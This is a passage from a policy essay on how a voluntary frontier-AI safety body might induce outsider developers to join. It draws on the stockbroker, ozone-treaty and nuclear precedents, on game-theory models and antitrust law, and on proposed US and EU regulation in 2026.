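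Shad asked Congress to end the choice anyway, mainly because it wasted money. The SEC had to maintain its own rules and inspections for a small group of firms, duplicating the NASD's work, and an internal study projected that the cost would rise. Shad also argued that an industry body can enforce ethical standards in areas that a government agency cannot easily police. The insurers' old fear no longer seemed justified, since most of them had joined the NASD and it had accommodated them.

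The outsiders put up little resistance. The NASD offered to waive its joining fee and most of its exams, and the three largest directly regulated firms decided to join before the law changed. Shad expected this to cut the number of people under direct SEC regulation from about 18,000 to 3,000. In June 1983, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 98-38* (1983) made it illegal for a broker to trade outside the exchanges without joining a registered association. The SEC (1984) reported that about 600 firms moved to the NASD's supervision.

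Compulsory membership solved the problem of outsiders but did not guarantee good inspections. GAO's *Securities Regulation* (1986), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the SEC had caught hundreds of violations that the industry's own bodies had missed.

Some firms were also exempt from joining. The law allowed the SEC to make exceptions, and the SEC kept one dating from 1965 for traders on the floor of an exchange who occasionally did a little business elsewhere. A change in 1976 let these firms trade their own money off the exchange without limit, as long as they did so through another broker. The SEC's *Exemption for Certain Exchange Members* (2023), the rule that narrowed the exception, reports that 64 brokers were still outside FINRA in April 2023. They accounted for about $405 billion of share trading away from the exchanges, or 5.6% of the total, and one firm was responsible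 for more than half of that amount. These brokers still had to follow the rules of the exchanges they belonged to, but once computers had replaced the trading floor, high-speed trading companies could use an exception made for a few floor traders.

### The ozone layer: a treaty with a trade ban

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. The gases drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Any country that stops using them protects everyone, so one would expect many countries to free-ride by continuing to use CFCs while others stop.

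The Montreal Protocol, which governments agreed in 1987, at first required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. A country that stayed out would benefit from the others' cuts. Its factories might also take over the others' business by selling their customers CFCs and refrigerators that contained them, which economists call leakage.

The treaty blocked that business. Members had to stop importing CFCs from outsiders in 1990. From 1993 they could not export CFCs to outsiders either, or import products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. But an outsider could escape these bans without signing the treaty if it showed that it met the treaty's limits.

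Threats to cut off trade are often hard to believe, because a ban also hurts the country that imposes it. Barrett explained in the 2003 book *Environment and Statecraft* why the Montreal Protocol's threat to ban CFC trade with non-members was credible. If members had kept trading with outsiders, their CFC industries would have moved abroad and the treaty would have done little to protect the ozone layer. Once enough countries had joined, members were therefore better off enforcing the ban than ignoring it.

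The number of members matters because a trade ban by a few small countries is easy to ignore. Suppose, using invented figures, that joining leaves a country $30 million worse off before counting any trade losses, and that an outsider loses $1 million for each member that stops trading with it. With 20 members, staying out costs $20 million, so the country stays out. With 40, staying out costs $40 million, so the country joins, which makes staying out more expensive for the next one. In Barrett's pollution model, each new member made staying out more tempting, but the trade ban reversed that effect.

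To get past this tipping point, the protocol had a minimum-participation clause. It could take effect only after at least 11 parties, together responsible for two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it. Enough parties ratified it for it to start in January 1989, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

The trade ban was only part of the reason nearly every country joined the Montreal Protocol. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars, is the usual example of a country the ban persuaded to join. But China and India held out until the richer members agreed in 1990 to pay developing countries' costs, and joined in the next two years. Developing countries also got ten extra years to make their cuts. Companies such as DuPont were developing substitutes for CFCs and stood to gain if everyone had to buy them. CFCs were so dangerous to the United States that,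 by its government's estimate, cutting them would have been worthwhile even if it had acted alone. Because nearly every country joined, members rarely had to use the ban, so its separate effect is hard to measure.

Cheating did occur later. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Others then traced much of the increase to eastern China using air samples alone, without inspecting any factories.

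### How AI compares

| Case | Possible members | Can others detect a breach? | What an outsider could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | About 1,500 US firms | Partly, from public emissions data | The cost of the codes |
| Nuclear power | A few dozen US utilities | Usually, through inspections | Very little |
| Stockbrokers | 5,724 US firms in 1962 | Partly, though inspectors missed many | Lighter rules until 1964, but worse prices |
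| Ozone | Every country | Yes, from air samples, after a delay | The CFC business that members gave up |
| Frontier AI | Perhaps a dozen developers | Often not before release | Customers and perhaps a lasting lead |

AI is most like nuclear power in its number of companies. A dozen chief executives could meet and hear each other's inspection results, and King and Lenox cite INPO's small membership as one reason it did better than Responsible Care. But about nine in ten chemical firms never joined Responsible Care, and none of them could have undone the members' work alone, whereas a single frontier AI developer might.

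AI developers also share a reputation, as Anthropic acknowledged when it warned investors that one company's accident could hurt the whole industry. That gives them a reason to form a safety body, but the body won't necessarily be a good one. King and Lenox observe that the chemical association was protecting its members' reputation rather than the air and water, and that it could do so by changing public opinion instead of reducing emissions. An AI body founded after a scandal would also be tempted to improve the industry's image instead of its safety.

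The White House accord of September 2026 has some of Responsible Care's weaknesses, such as self-designed controls and no penalties. But it requires external auditors from the start, which Responsible Care added only after more than a decade. Whether the auditors help will depend on what they can see. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because every factory above a certain size had to report its emissions by law, and they doubted such a study would be possible in many other industries. Outsiders have no comparable record of what AI developers do with their unreleased models.

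The nuclear institute's success depends on conditions that AI mostly lacks. Utilities needed licences and insurance, and they were not racing one another. No American developer needs a licence to train a model, and Anthropic went public despite its doubts about getting adequate insurance. Anthropic's cuts to METR's published assessment also suggest that developers compete too directly to be as open with one another as utilities were.

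The brokers' experience gives more reason to think that outsiders can be persuaded to join. Insurance firms stayed out of the NASD partly because they expected their rivals to run it, and many joined once it had made room for them. The head of Cohere now makes a similar complaint about AI, accusing the largest American developers of forming a cartel. Mark's proposal on the EA Forum for an AI body modelled on FINRA would give every member company a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by the government. This might reassure a smaller developer, but it would not persuade one that stays out because it wants to go faster.

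But Congress took 45 years to close the brokers' gap, a delay that was tolerable because the outsiders were few and did limited harm. AI developers' leads last for months, so a fix that slow would come too late. The forgotten exception for floor traders also shows that an exemption that looks harmless when legislators write it can become important when the technology changes. A rule that exempts AI models below a certain amount of training computation could end up exempting increasingly capable models as developers learn to do more with less computation.

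The ozone treaty shows that a penalty for staying out can work across borders, but that penalty relied on goods that customs officers could stop. They can't stop people from downloading an open-weight model or buying access to a closed one from a foreign company over the internet. The chips used to train models are a closer match to CFCs because they are physical goods. But Barrett's argument about credibility may not apply to chips, because a country that refused to buy foreign CFCs was protecting its own manufacturers, whereas one that stops selling chips loses the sales.

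International membership alone has been easier to achieve. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of Responsible Care, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, though a code is easier to adopt when it demands little. The nuclear industry is a better precedent. In 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster and before the Cold War had ended, operators from both sides founded a worldwide counterpart to INPO in Moscow, and their engineers began inspecting each other's plants. They could agree to this because Soviet and American operators were not competing for the same customers. American and Chinese AI developers do compete for the same customers, and their governments also see the technology as a source of military power.

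## What can members do by themselves to bring an outsider in?

Members can make joining more attractive by sharing things that outsiders want, and make staying out harder by turning customers, recruits or suppliers against developers that refuse. Worley suggested both in 2018, mentioning patent agreements, a secure forum for trade secrets, social pressure and a cartel that shuts non-members out of the market. Most of the lawful inducements look small beside the gain from racing, between $0.4 trillion and $2 trillion in Worley's example. The stronger measures could break American antitrust law.

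### What members could offer

A benefit can persuade an outsider to join only if members can keep it from developers that stay outside. The table gives a rough judgement of seven possible benefits.

| Benefit | Can members keep it from outsiders? | Could it match the gain from racing? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Only while it stays secret | Unlikely |
| Research that improves capability | Yes, for a while | Perhaps, but it would speed up the frontier |
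| Incident reports | Yes, but the outsider stays more dangerous | Unlikely |
| Computing power for safety tests | Yes | No |
| Insurance | Yes, if insurers agree | No |
| Customers | Partly, through a safety certificate | Perhaps |
| Recruits | No, people choose for themselves | Only for a developer short of researchers |

Patents are a weak way to stop outsiders from using members' safety research. A patent owner can refuse others permission to use a method but has to publish it, so an outsider could read the patent, use the method in a private training run and probably never get caught. Trade secrets are easier to keep from outsiders, but an employee who knows them could take them to a new employer.

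Members could address an outsider's main worry, losing ground, by sharing research that improves capability. A developer that received nine rivals' discoveries might hardly fall behind. But the frontier would then advance faster, the opposite of what a safety body wants. Developers also guard this research closely, as Anthropic did when it removed evidence from METR's published assessment.

*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) lists other things developers could share, including reports of accidents and near misses, joint testing and computing power. Some sharing has already begun. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that in April 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese developers from copying their models. Warnings about suspicious accounts are easy to restrict to members, and Meta might want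 them, but they would not attract a developer that depends on copying.

Shared computing power for safety tests is worth little to an outsider. Anthropic has committed to buying about $800 billion of computing power, and in one sample week its safety work used about 6% of its research computing. Even if safety took 6% of everything Anthropic has ordered, and a safety body paid for all of it, the company would save $48 billion. In Worley's example, that would offset a drop of just over one percentage point in a developer's chance of being first. The real saving would be smaller, because the members would have to pay for the shared computers.

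Members could also attract outsiders by sharing a model. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a consortium that looks for security flaws in critical infrastructure, gives its members exclusive access to Mythos Preview, as the newsletter article *The “Safety” Cartel* explains. Access to a strong model is valuable to a bank or a software company, but a frontier developer would want it much less because it has its own models.

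Insurance helped to keep American nuclear operators in their industry's safety body, and an AI insurer could likewise serve only members. But if a policy covered $10 billion of damage and the chance of a full claim were 1% a year, a fair premium would be $100 million, and an outsider could pay several times that and barely notice. Insurers also prefer independent risks, and a dozen developers with similar training methods might all need to claim at once.

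Customers could matter much more. In Worley's example, a racer that takes 60% of the market gains $0.4 trillion by racing. If a safety certificate led a tenth of the whole market to switch from the racer to its careful rival, each would have half and the gain would disappear. If the racer would otherwise take the whole market, half of it would have to switch.

Askell and colleagues point out that customers find it hard to judge how safe a complex AI system is, so a certificate would help buyers. But customers mostly pay for the kinds of safety that protect them. A bank, for example, has little reason to pay extra for a model that is less capable of designing biological weapons. An outsider could also hire a respected auditor and advertise the results without joining.

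The need to recruit researchers may constrain some companies. Askell and colleagues note that technology workers have shown they care a lot about the social effects of what they build. A well-known outsider might therefore lose some researchers to members, especially if the press keeps asking why it won't join. But fewer than one in ten employees at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, and some researchers may prefer a company with fewer rules. Social pressure would have even less effect on a military laboratory that has no customers and keeps its work secret.

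### Should members publish what they learn?

When members publish a safety finding, they protect people from the outsider's models as well as their own, but they also give the outsider one less reason to join. Keeping the finding secret preserves that reason but leaves the outsider more dangerous in the meantime.

Suppose again that nine careful members each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster, a careless outsider has a 10% chance, and these risks are independent. The total risk is 18%. If the members publish a technique that halves the outsider's risk, the total falls to 13%. If they keep it secret, and this persuades the outsider to join and become as careful as they are, the total falls to 10%. Assuming the outsider would never join once it had the technique for free, secrecy is better only if it makes the outsider at least 56% likely to join. Withholding one safety technique is very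 unlikely to have that effect on a developer that expects to make hundreds of billions of dollars by racing.

Members should therefore probably publish findings that would make an outsider safer, and reserve services for themselves. For example, they could publish a test for dangerous behaviour but let only members use the body's laboratory and engineers to run it. They could also tell members about a security flaw first and everyone else a few weeks later, but even a short delay would leave the outsider's users exposed.

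This reasoning holds only if the outsider would use what the members publish. It probably would if the technique also made its model more reliable, but if the technique took an extra month of training, a developer that stayed out to go faster might ignore it.

### Five factors that make cooperation likelier

Askell and colleagues identify five factors that help companies cooperate on safety. Four concern a company's payoffs, and the fifth is how much it trusts the other company.

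| Factor | What it means | How members could increase it |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each company expects the other to be careful | Let inspectors in and publish their conclusions |
| Shared upside | Being careful together pays well | Offer a certificate that customers value |
| Low exposure | A company that is careful alone loses little | Let members relax a costly rule if an outsider overtakes them |
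| Low advantage | A company that races alone gains little | Persuade customers to avoid developers that stay out |
| Shared downside | Racing together pays badly | Publish evidence of the danger to the racers themselves |

Suppose a company expects its rival to be careful with probability *p*. Write *a* for its payoff if both are careful, *b* if only the company itself is, *c* if only the rival is, and *d* if neither is. It does better by being careful when

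*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

In an invented example, *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *c* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.3, in trillions of dollars. The race is dangerous enough that a company would rather be careful if its rival is careful, but would race if its rival races. It should be careful only if it is more than 60% sure its rival will be. Raising *a* or *b* by $0.1 trillion, or lowering *c* or *d* by the same amount, reduces this threshold to 50%. So a membership benefit of $100 billion could change the company's decision in a close case.

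In Worley's original numbers, racing pays $2 trillion more whatever the rival does, so even complete trust in the rival would not make a profit-seeking company careful. An outsider that thinks the danger is small will see its choice in much the same way. Better evidence of the danger might persuade it, and Askell and colleagues recommend correcting mistaken beliefs about the risks and about how far companies' interests conflict.

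They also describe how trust can build on itself. If one company shows more trust in another, for example by disclosing its plans, the other has more reason to trust it in return. A loss of trust can spread in the same way. Companies that deal with one another for years have time to build trust and to punish a betrayal. They may not have that time if a sudden advance could settle the race.

### A pledge that punishes only those who break it

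Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, study a scheme in which developers can refuse to commit to safety without penalty. Only a developer that commits and then cheats can be punished. The scheme is close to how a voluntary body works.

Their model closely resembles the race game that Fernández Domingos and Han later gave to volunteers, but its prize is much larger. Each player is either always safe or always unsafe. As before, an unsafe player moves faster, but if it wins, it may lose everything it has earned.

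The results depend on the chance of disaster. Below 33%, two unsafe players do better than two safe ones because they reach the prize sooner. Above 78%, players tend to choose safety without any agreement. Between those figures, both players would do better if both chose safety, but each is tempted to race.

The following payoffs come from Han and colleagues' formulas, assuming a 60% risk of disaster. They are average points per round, before subtracting any points for making a commitment.

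| A player's choice | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 61 | 30.8 |

Han and colleagues then let players commit to safety before the race. The commitment takes effect only if both players agree to it, and a player that offers to commit will race if its rival refuses. Some players commit and then cheat. Others keep their word and punish cheats by slowing them down, which also slows the punisher.

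A developer that never commits is therefore never punished, but it also loses the chance to exploit a careful rival. It would earn 61 by racing against a safe player, but instead it meets another racer and earns 30.8. Two committed players earn 51 each. In the model, players copy whoever is doing well, so in the lower part of the middle zone most end up committing, keeping their word and punishing cheats. At higher risks, most players are safe without committing, and at low risks, players who race without committing take over.

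The punishment has to slow the cheat more than it slows the punisher. If it slows both equally, some players still commit and then cheat. The results are similar when an outside institution punishes the cheats.

This is the most encouraging model for a voluntary body, but it depends on members being able to act safely with one rival and unsafely with another. A real developer usually has one frontier model, which it can't train both carefully for the benefit of fellow members and recklessly to keep up with an outsider. A single developer's refusal to commit would therefore end everyone's restraint if all the members raced in response, and if they stayed safe, the outsider could exploit them again.

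The model also counts only the players' own earnings. Han and colleagues treat racing as desirable when the risk of disaster is below 33%, because the racers earn more that way. That might be reasonable if the disaster were only a failed product, but people who could die in an AI disaster would want developers to be careful even if the risk were far lower.

### Shutting an outsider out of the market

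Members could try to deprive an outsider of something it needs. For example, cloud companies in the body might agree not to rent it computing power. That would be a group boycott, in which competitors agree to restrict somebody else's ability to compete.

The main American antitrust statute, the Sherman Act, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. According to its guidance, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of two federal antitrust enforcers, also considers whether an agreement is reasonably necessary to achieve those benefits. A few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without considering any justification. Price-fixing is almost always illegal per se, and group boycotts sometimes are (LexBlog, 2018).

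The 1961 Supreme Court case *Radiant Burners* involved conduct uncomfortably close to what a safety body might do. A gas industry association refused to approve a company's heater, and gas suppliers then refused to provide gas for it. The company said the association's tests were arbitrary and influenced by the company's competitors. The Court allowed the company to sue.

Refusing membership carries less legal risk than organising a boycott. In 1985 the US Supreme Court held that a cooperative of office-supply shops had not automatically broken antitrust law by expelling one of them. The expulsion might have been automatically illegal if the cooperative had dominated its market or controlled something that competitors needed. A body run by the leading AI developers would be more likely to meet one of those conditions than the cooperative was. A company acting alone can usually refuse to deal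 with an outsider, because there is no agreement between companies.

### Why an agreement to slow down is risky

Courts are also suspicious of agreements between competitors to limit how much they produce or sell, because such limits normally raise prices, as the consumer guide *Illegal Business Practices* explains. A joint pause in AI development is an agreement to stop making and releasing products for a while, so a court might treat it as illegal per se.

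Felstead considers the legal risk of a pause low if each developer decides for itself and high if they sign a contract to pause together. A scheme in which each developer signs separately with a shared auditor is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. If a statute required the pause, the companies would be obeying the law rather than conspiring.

The features that make a pause effective also make it easier to prove that competitors had an agreement. Felstead lists commitments, duties to notify one another, verification and consequences for breaking the deal. A safety body needs all of these to stop its members from cheating. A looser arrangement would carry less legal risk, but its members would be more likely to break it.

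Even under the rule of reason, the companies might not be able to defend a pause by arguing that it made people safer. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers, which Worley lists as an example of self-regulation, forbade its members to compete for work on price. It argued that price competition would lead to inferior engineering and endanger the public. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978).

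The Court called the argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition was generally good for the public, so an industry could not defend a restraint by arguing that competition was dangerous. The Court accepted that ethical rules can sometimes promote competition, but refused to make an exception just because engineers' work affects public safety.

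Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to an AI pause that followed a failed safety test, because the harm could be catastrophic and would mostly fall on people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers have to consider what it could lose if the court ruled against the pause. Private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government chooses not to.

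Uncertainty about antitrust law may already discourage useful work. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models that were already public. Felstead suggests that they may have left out unreleased models because they feared antitrust scrutiny.

### The requests for an exemption in 2026

In a September 2026 essay calling for a slower pace, Amodei asked the US government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Six days later, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google. They claim the companies agreed to slow down when their leaders publicly endorsed Amodei's proposal (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

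The plaintiffs do not object to any company slowing down by itself. They argue, in a complaint quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, that antitrust law does "not permit competitors to decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". This is essentially the Supreme Court's reasoning in the engineers' case. The plaintiffs may struggle to prove that there was an agreement, since public support for an essay is much vaguer than a contract.

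Officials were cool towards the request. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust work, was more open, saying on 17 September that the department was considering whether to update its guidelines on sharing cyberattack information to cover AI, and that it would meet any developer with a concern. At that point none had asked for a meeting, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. By 7 October AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants'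 Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

The two agencies had started a separate inquiry before the dispute. They withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and in February 2026 they asked the public what should replace them. Comments closed in May, but the agencies had issued no replacement when *The "Safety" Cartel* appeared in mid-2026. In November, antitrust experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, for its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still asking for guidance on AI, though most of them opposed a formal exemption. The Justice Department published AI guidance on 3 December, but Smalley's *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (2026) describes it as advice on how prosecutors will judge a company's internal controls.

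Developers can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a specific plan. Lent and Schwartz (2026), in *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*, report that the department relaunched this service in July 2026, then in August withdrew a letter it had issued to a company in 1987. A letter is therefore useful, but the department can later withdraw it. Agency guidance also gives limited protection, because it describes what the agencies will do and doesn't stop private lawsuits. Only Congress can create a new antitrust exemption.

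Existing law probably allows members to share warnings about attacks and flaws in their models. In a 2014 policy statement, the antitrust agencies said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* considers the statement a good precedent for such sharing, but a poor one for agreements about release dates or the pace of development. Congress has also given joint research projects some protection, although Felstead notes that this excludes agreements to restrict output.

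### Would the body protect incumbents?

Critics of these plans argue that the largest developers could use a safety body to protect themselves from competition. If the founders choose which tests a model must pass, they influence when a rival can release its model. They can set requirements that they already meet and that a smaller company would need a year to satisfy. If they also control a certificate that customers demand, a developer that disagrees with the rules has to accept them or lose business. A body that is more effective at making outsiders join also has more power to harm honest competitors.

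The leading developers also have financial ties to each other. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google's parent company have stakes in Anthropic. These investors would set rules for companies that compete with their investments. A joint slowdown could let the leading developers spend less on research while still charging for existing models, and customers would have no better models to switch to.

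Industries have misused safety standards before. In the early 1980s, American makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to vote down a plastic alternative. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that antitrust law applied to their actions. Plastic conduit did raise some questions about fire safety, which shows how hard it can be to tell a real safety concern from one raised to block a competitor.

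Members' attempts to pressure other developers may make them more determined to stay out if those developers see the body as self-serving, as some critics do. Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. Aidan Gomez of Cohere argued that a small group of commercially aligned companies should not write the rules behind an antitrust waiver. China Daily described the plan as a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

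Askell and colleagues point out that companies can agree not to compete by cutting safety and still compete on research and products. A safety body could admit any developer on equal terms, give outsiders a say in the standards, publish the reasons for each decision and let a rejected developer appeal to someone independent. It could apply its strictest rules only to the most capable models, so that the founders would bear most of the burden.

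The body could also work without an antitrust exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that legitimate cooperation on safety and security doesn't need one. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, similarly thinks that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. OpenAI said in September that it didn't need a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google.

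These replies are fairly convincing for joint testing and incident reporting, which a smaller developer could join at little cost. They are much weaker for a joint slowdown or a boycott. A slowdown might cost the leaders a great deal, so it would be an odd choice for companies that only want to protect their profits. But the public would have to trust competitors to decide how long it lasted and whom it covered. One of the Chamber's experts thought the major developers had already shown that they would not put safety first, and wanted the government to regulate frontier models itself.

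## Can governments compel an outsider to take part?

A government can pass a law to compel a developer on its own territory, but it has little direct power over one abroad. It could order every frontier developer to join an industry body, as Congress did with stockbrokers in 1983. It could instead impose safety rules on every developer directly. Or it could keep membership optional and punish developers that stay out, for example by denying them chips. By December 2026 the European Union had binding rules for frontier developers, while the US Congress was still debating them.

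### Compulsory membership

Thomas proposes that Congress create a supervising agency and require every AI company above certain thresholds to join a self-regulatory organisation (SRO). The thresholds could depend on computing power, revenue and research spending, so that they cover frontier developers but not startups. The agency would recognise the Frontier Model Forum as the SRO, and fees from developers would pay for it.

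Every member would have a seat on the board. The board could make small rule changes immediately, such as updating a test, but the agency could suspend them afterwards. Larger changes would need public comment and the agency's approval, with a legal deadline of months rather than years. The SRO could suspend models, impose fines and, in extreme cases, bar a company from operating. The agency would have the final say over penalties, and might also be able to sue if the SRO did nothing.

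Thomas does not describe a separate procedure for a company that refuses to join. The simplest approach would be to copy the 1983 law for brokers and make it illegal to train or release a frontier model without belonging to the self-regulatory organization (SRO). Being barred from the SRO would then be as ruinous for a developer as expulsion is for a broker.

Compulsion also removes much of a developer's reason to refuse. If all its close rivals have to follow the same rules, it loses almost none of its chance of being first (*q* in the participation condition) by complying. It loses more only if the law can't reach some of those rivals.

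In August 2026 Sacks objected that a body which reports to the government and tests models before release is not self-regulating. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, and predicted that models would wait in a queue while China won, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). He is right that such a body is not self-regulating, but the queue is the more serious problem. A firm deadline for the testers, like the 30 days in Hassabis's plan, would limit the wait.

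Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) objects that audits burden startups more than they burden large companies. Thomas answers that a frontier model already costs billions of dollars, so the cost of compliance hardly matters. That seems right as long as the thresholds exempt smaller companies.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* raises two harder problems. A body that saw every developer's unreleased models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, so a developer could have a legitimate reason not to join. There is also no settled science of measuring what a frontier model can do, so a law could force an outsider to take a test but couldn't ensure that the test was good.

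In July 2026 the Trump administration was reviewing a similar plan, for a regulator modelled on FINRA that would report to the SEC. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop it (Eastland and Cook, in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*). By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a voluntary body instead.

A legislature could also leave membership voluntary and offer members a benefit that only the law can give, such as protection from some lawsuits. Thomas describes proposals, including a California bill called SB-813, that would give this protection to companies that opted into a certified scheme. It may be a weak incentive, since developers already discount their liability for a catastrophe, and a company that isn't worried about a lawsuit won't give up much to avoid it.

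### Amodei's five principles

The alternative is to regulate developers directly, so that it no longer matters whether they have joined anything. In November 2026 Amodei outlined five principles for a law of this kind. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) summarises them:

1. Developers would have to assess the risks of an advanced model before training it or using it internally.
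2. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access much like an employee's.
4. Developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to develop more advanced ones.
5. Developers would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

A qualified agency could extend the waiting period considerably, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*, a Turkish report on the essay. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and thinks obeying the law should not protect a company from lawsuits.

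Some critics think the principles are too weak. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI told reporters that the waiting periods were "too fast" and would let companies get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so case-by-case approval might only give a dangerous company an official endorsement. thezvi worries that companies could game the risk reports, and points out that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's law and a separate one as its own policy.

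These objections matter more when the developer is unwilling. A company that stayed out of a voluntary body in order to move faster would probably write the least detailed report the law allowed. The waiting period is harder to evade, since a date is easier to check than a judgement about safety. But the law would still have to define which models are powerful enough to trigger it, and evaluators would have to confirm that nobody was using the new model for research during it.

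Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, has the opposite complaint, that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but never about controlling the officials who could switch it off (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)).

Others doubt that Anthropic means it. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI agrees with many of the principles, but notes that the company's lobbyists had promoted only one federal bill. That bill would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Amodei now says that passing the five principles will be one of his top priorities. Congress can test that commitment by writing the bill.

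A waiting period would slow every American developer equally, so none would lose ground to another, but they could all lose ground to China. If the law added three idle months to each six-month generation of models, American developers would progress at two-thirds of their former speed, and a Chinese developer at full speed would gain a month on them every three months. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than six to 12 months. At that rate, a six-month lead would last 18 months, and a 12-month lead would last three years.

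This is close to the worst case. The rule would only stop a developer from using its newest model to research better ones. Its other work could continue, and Chinese developers that copy American models would slow down too. thezvi also thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes.

### What the EU can do to a developer that signed nothing

The EU's AI Act binds any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever it is based and whether or not it signed the code of practice. Developers of the most capable models have the strictest duties. They must test the models, reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations belongs in this group.

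Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's sale, or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a developer solely for refusing to let it examine the model.

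The fine alone would not stop a developer determined to race ahead. For a company with Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, a fine of 3% of annual turnover would be about $2 billion. In Worley's example, a developer that races gains $400 billion even if it takes only 60% of the market. Losing its European customers would be a much heavier penalty than the fine.

The Act also has gaps that an outsider could use. It does not cover systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes, and it mostly exempts research done before a product reaches the market. A developer that kept its best model in-house to speed up its own research could probably avoid most of the law.

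### Where American legislation stands

The United States has no comparable federal law. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July 2026, would require developers of frontier models to publish information about those models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept independent reviews (Saxena 2026, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a company's work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The power would cover development and internal use as well as release, so it would apply even to a developer that never sold anything. But if an outsider was only skipping tests and moving fast, its model might not meet that standard until it was too late to do much.

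In November the Democrat Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, was rewriting it to add audits for recursive self-improvement. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A rival bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency was in place.

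Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, with 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes there, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67. The Trump administration has opposed binding safety rules, so many proposals may not become law before the 2028 election, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported no consensus on what a law should contain or whether it should override state laws. California, New York and Illinois have their own frontier AI safety laws, which remain in force for now.

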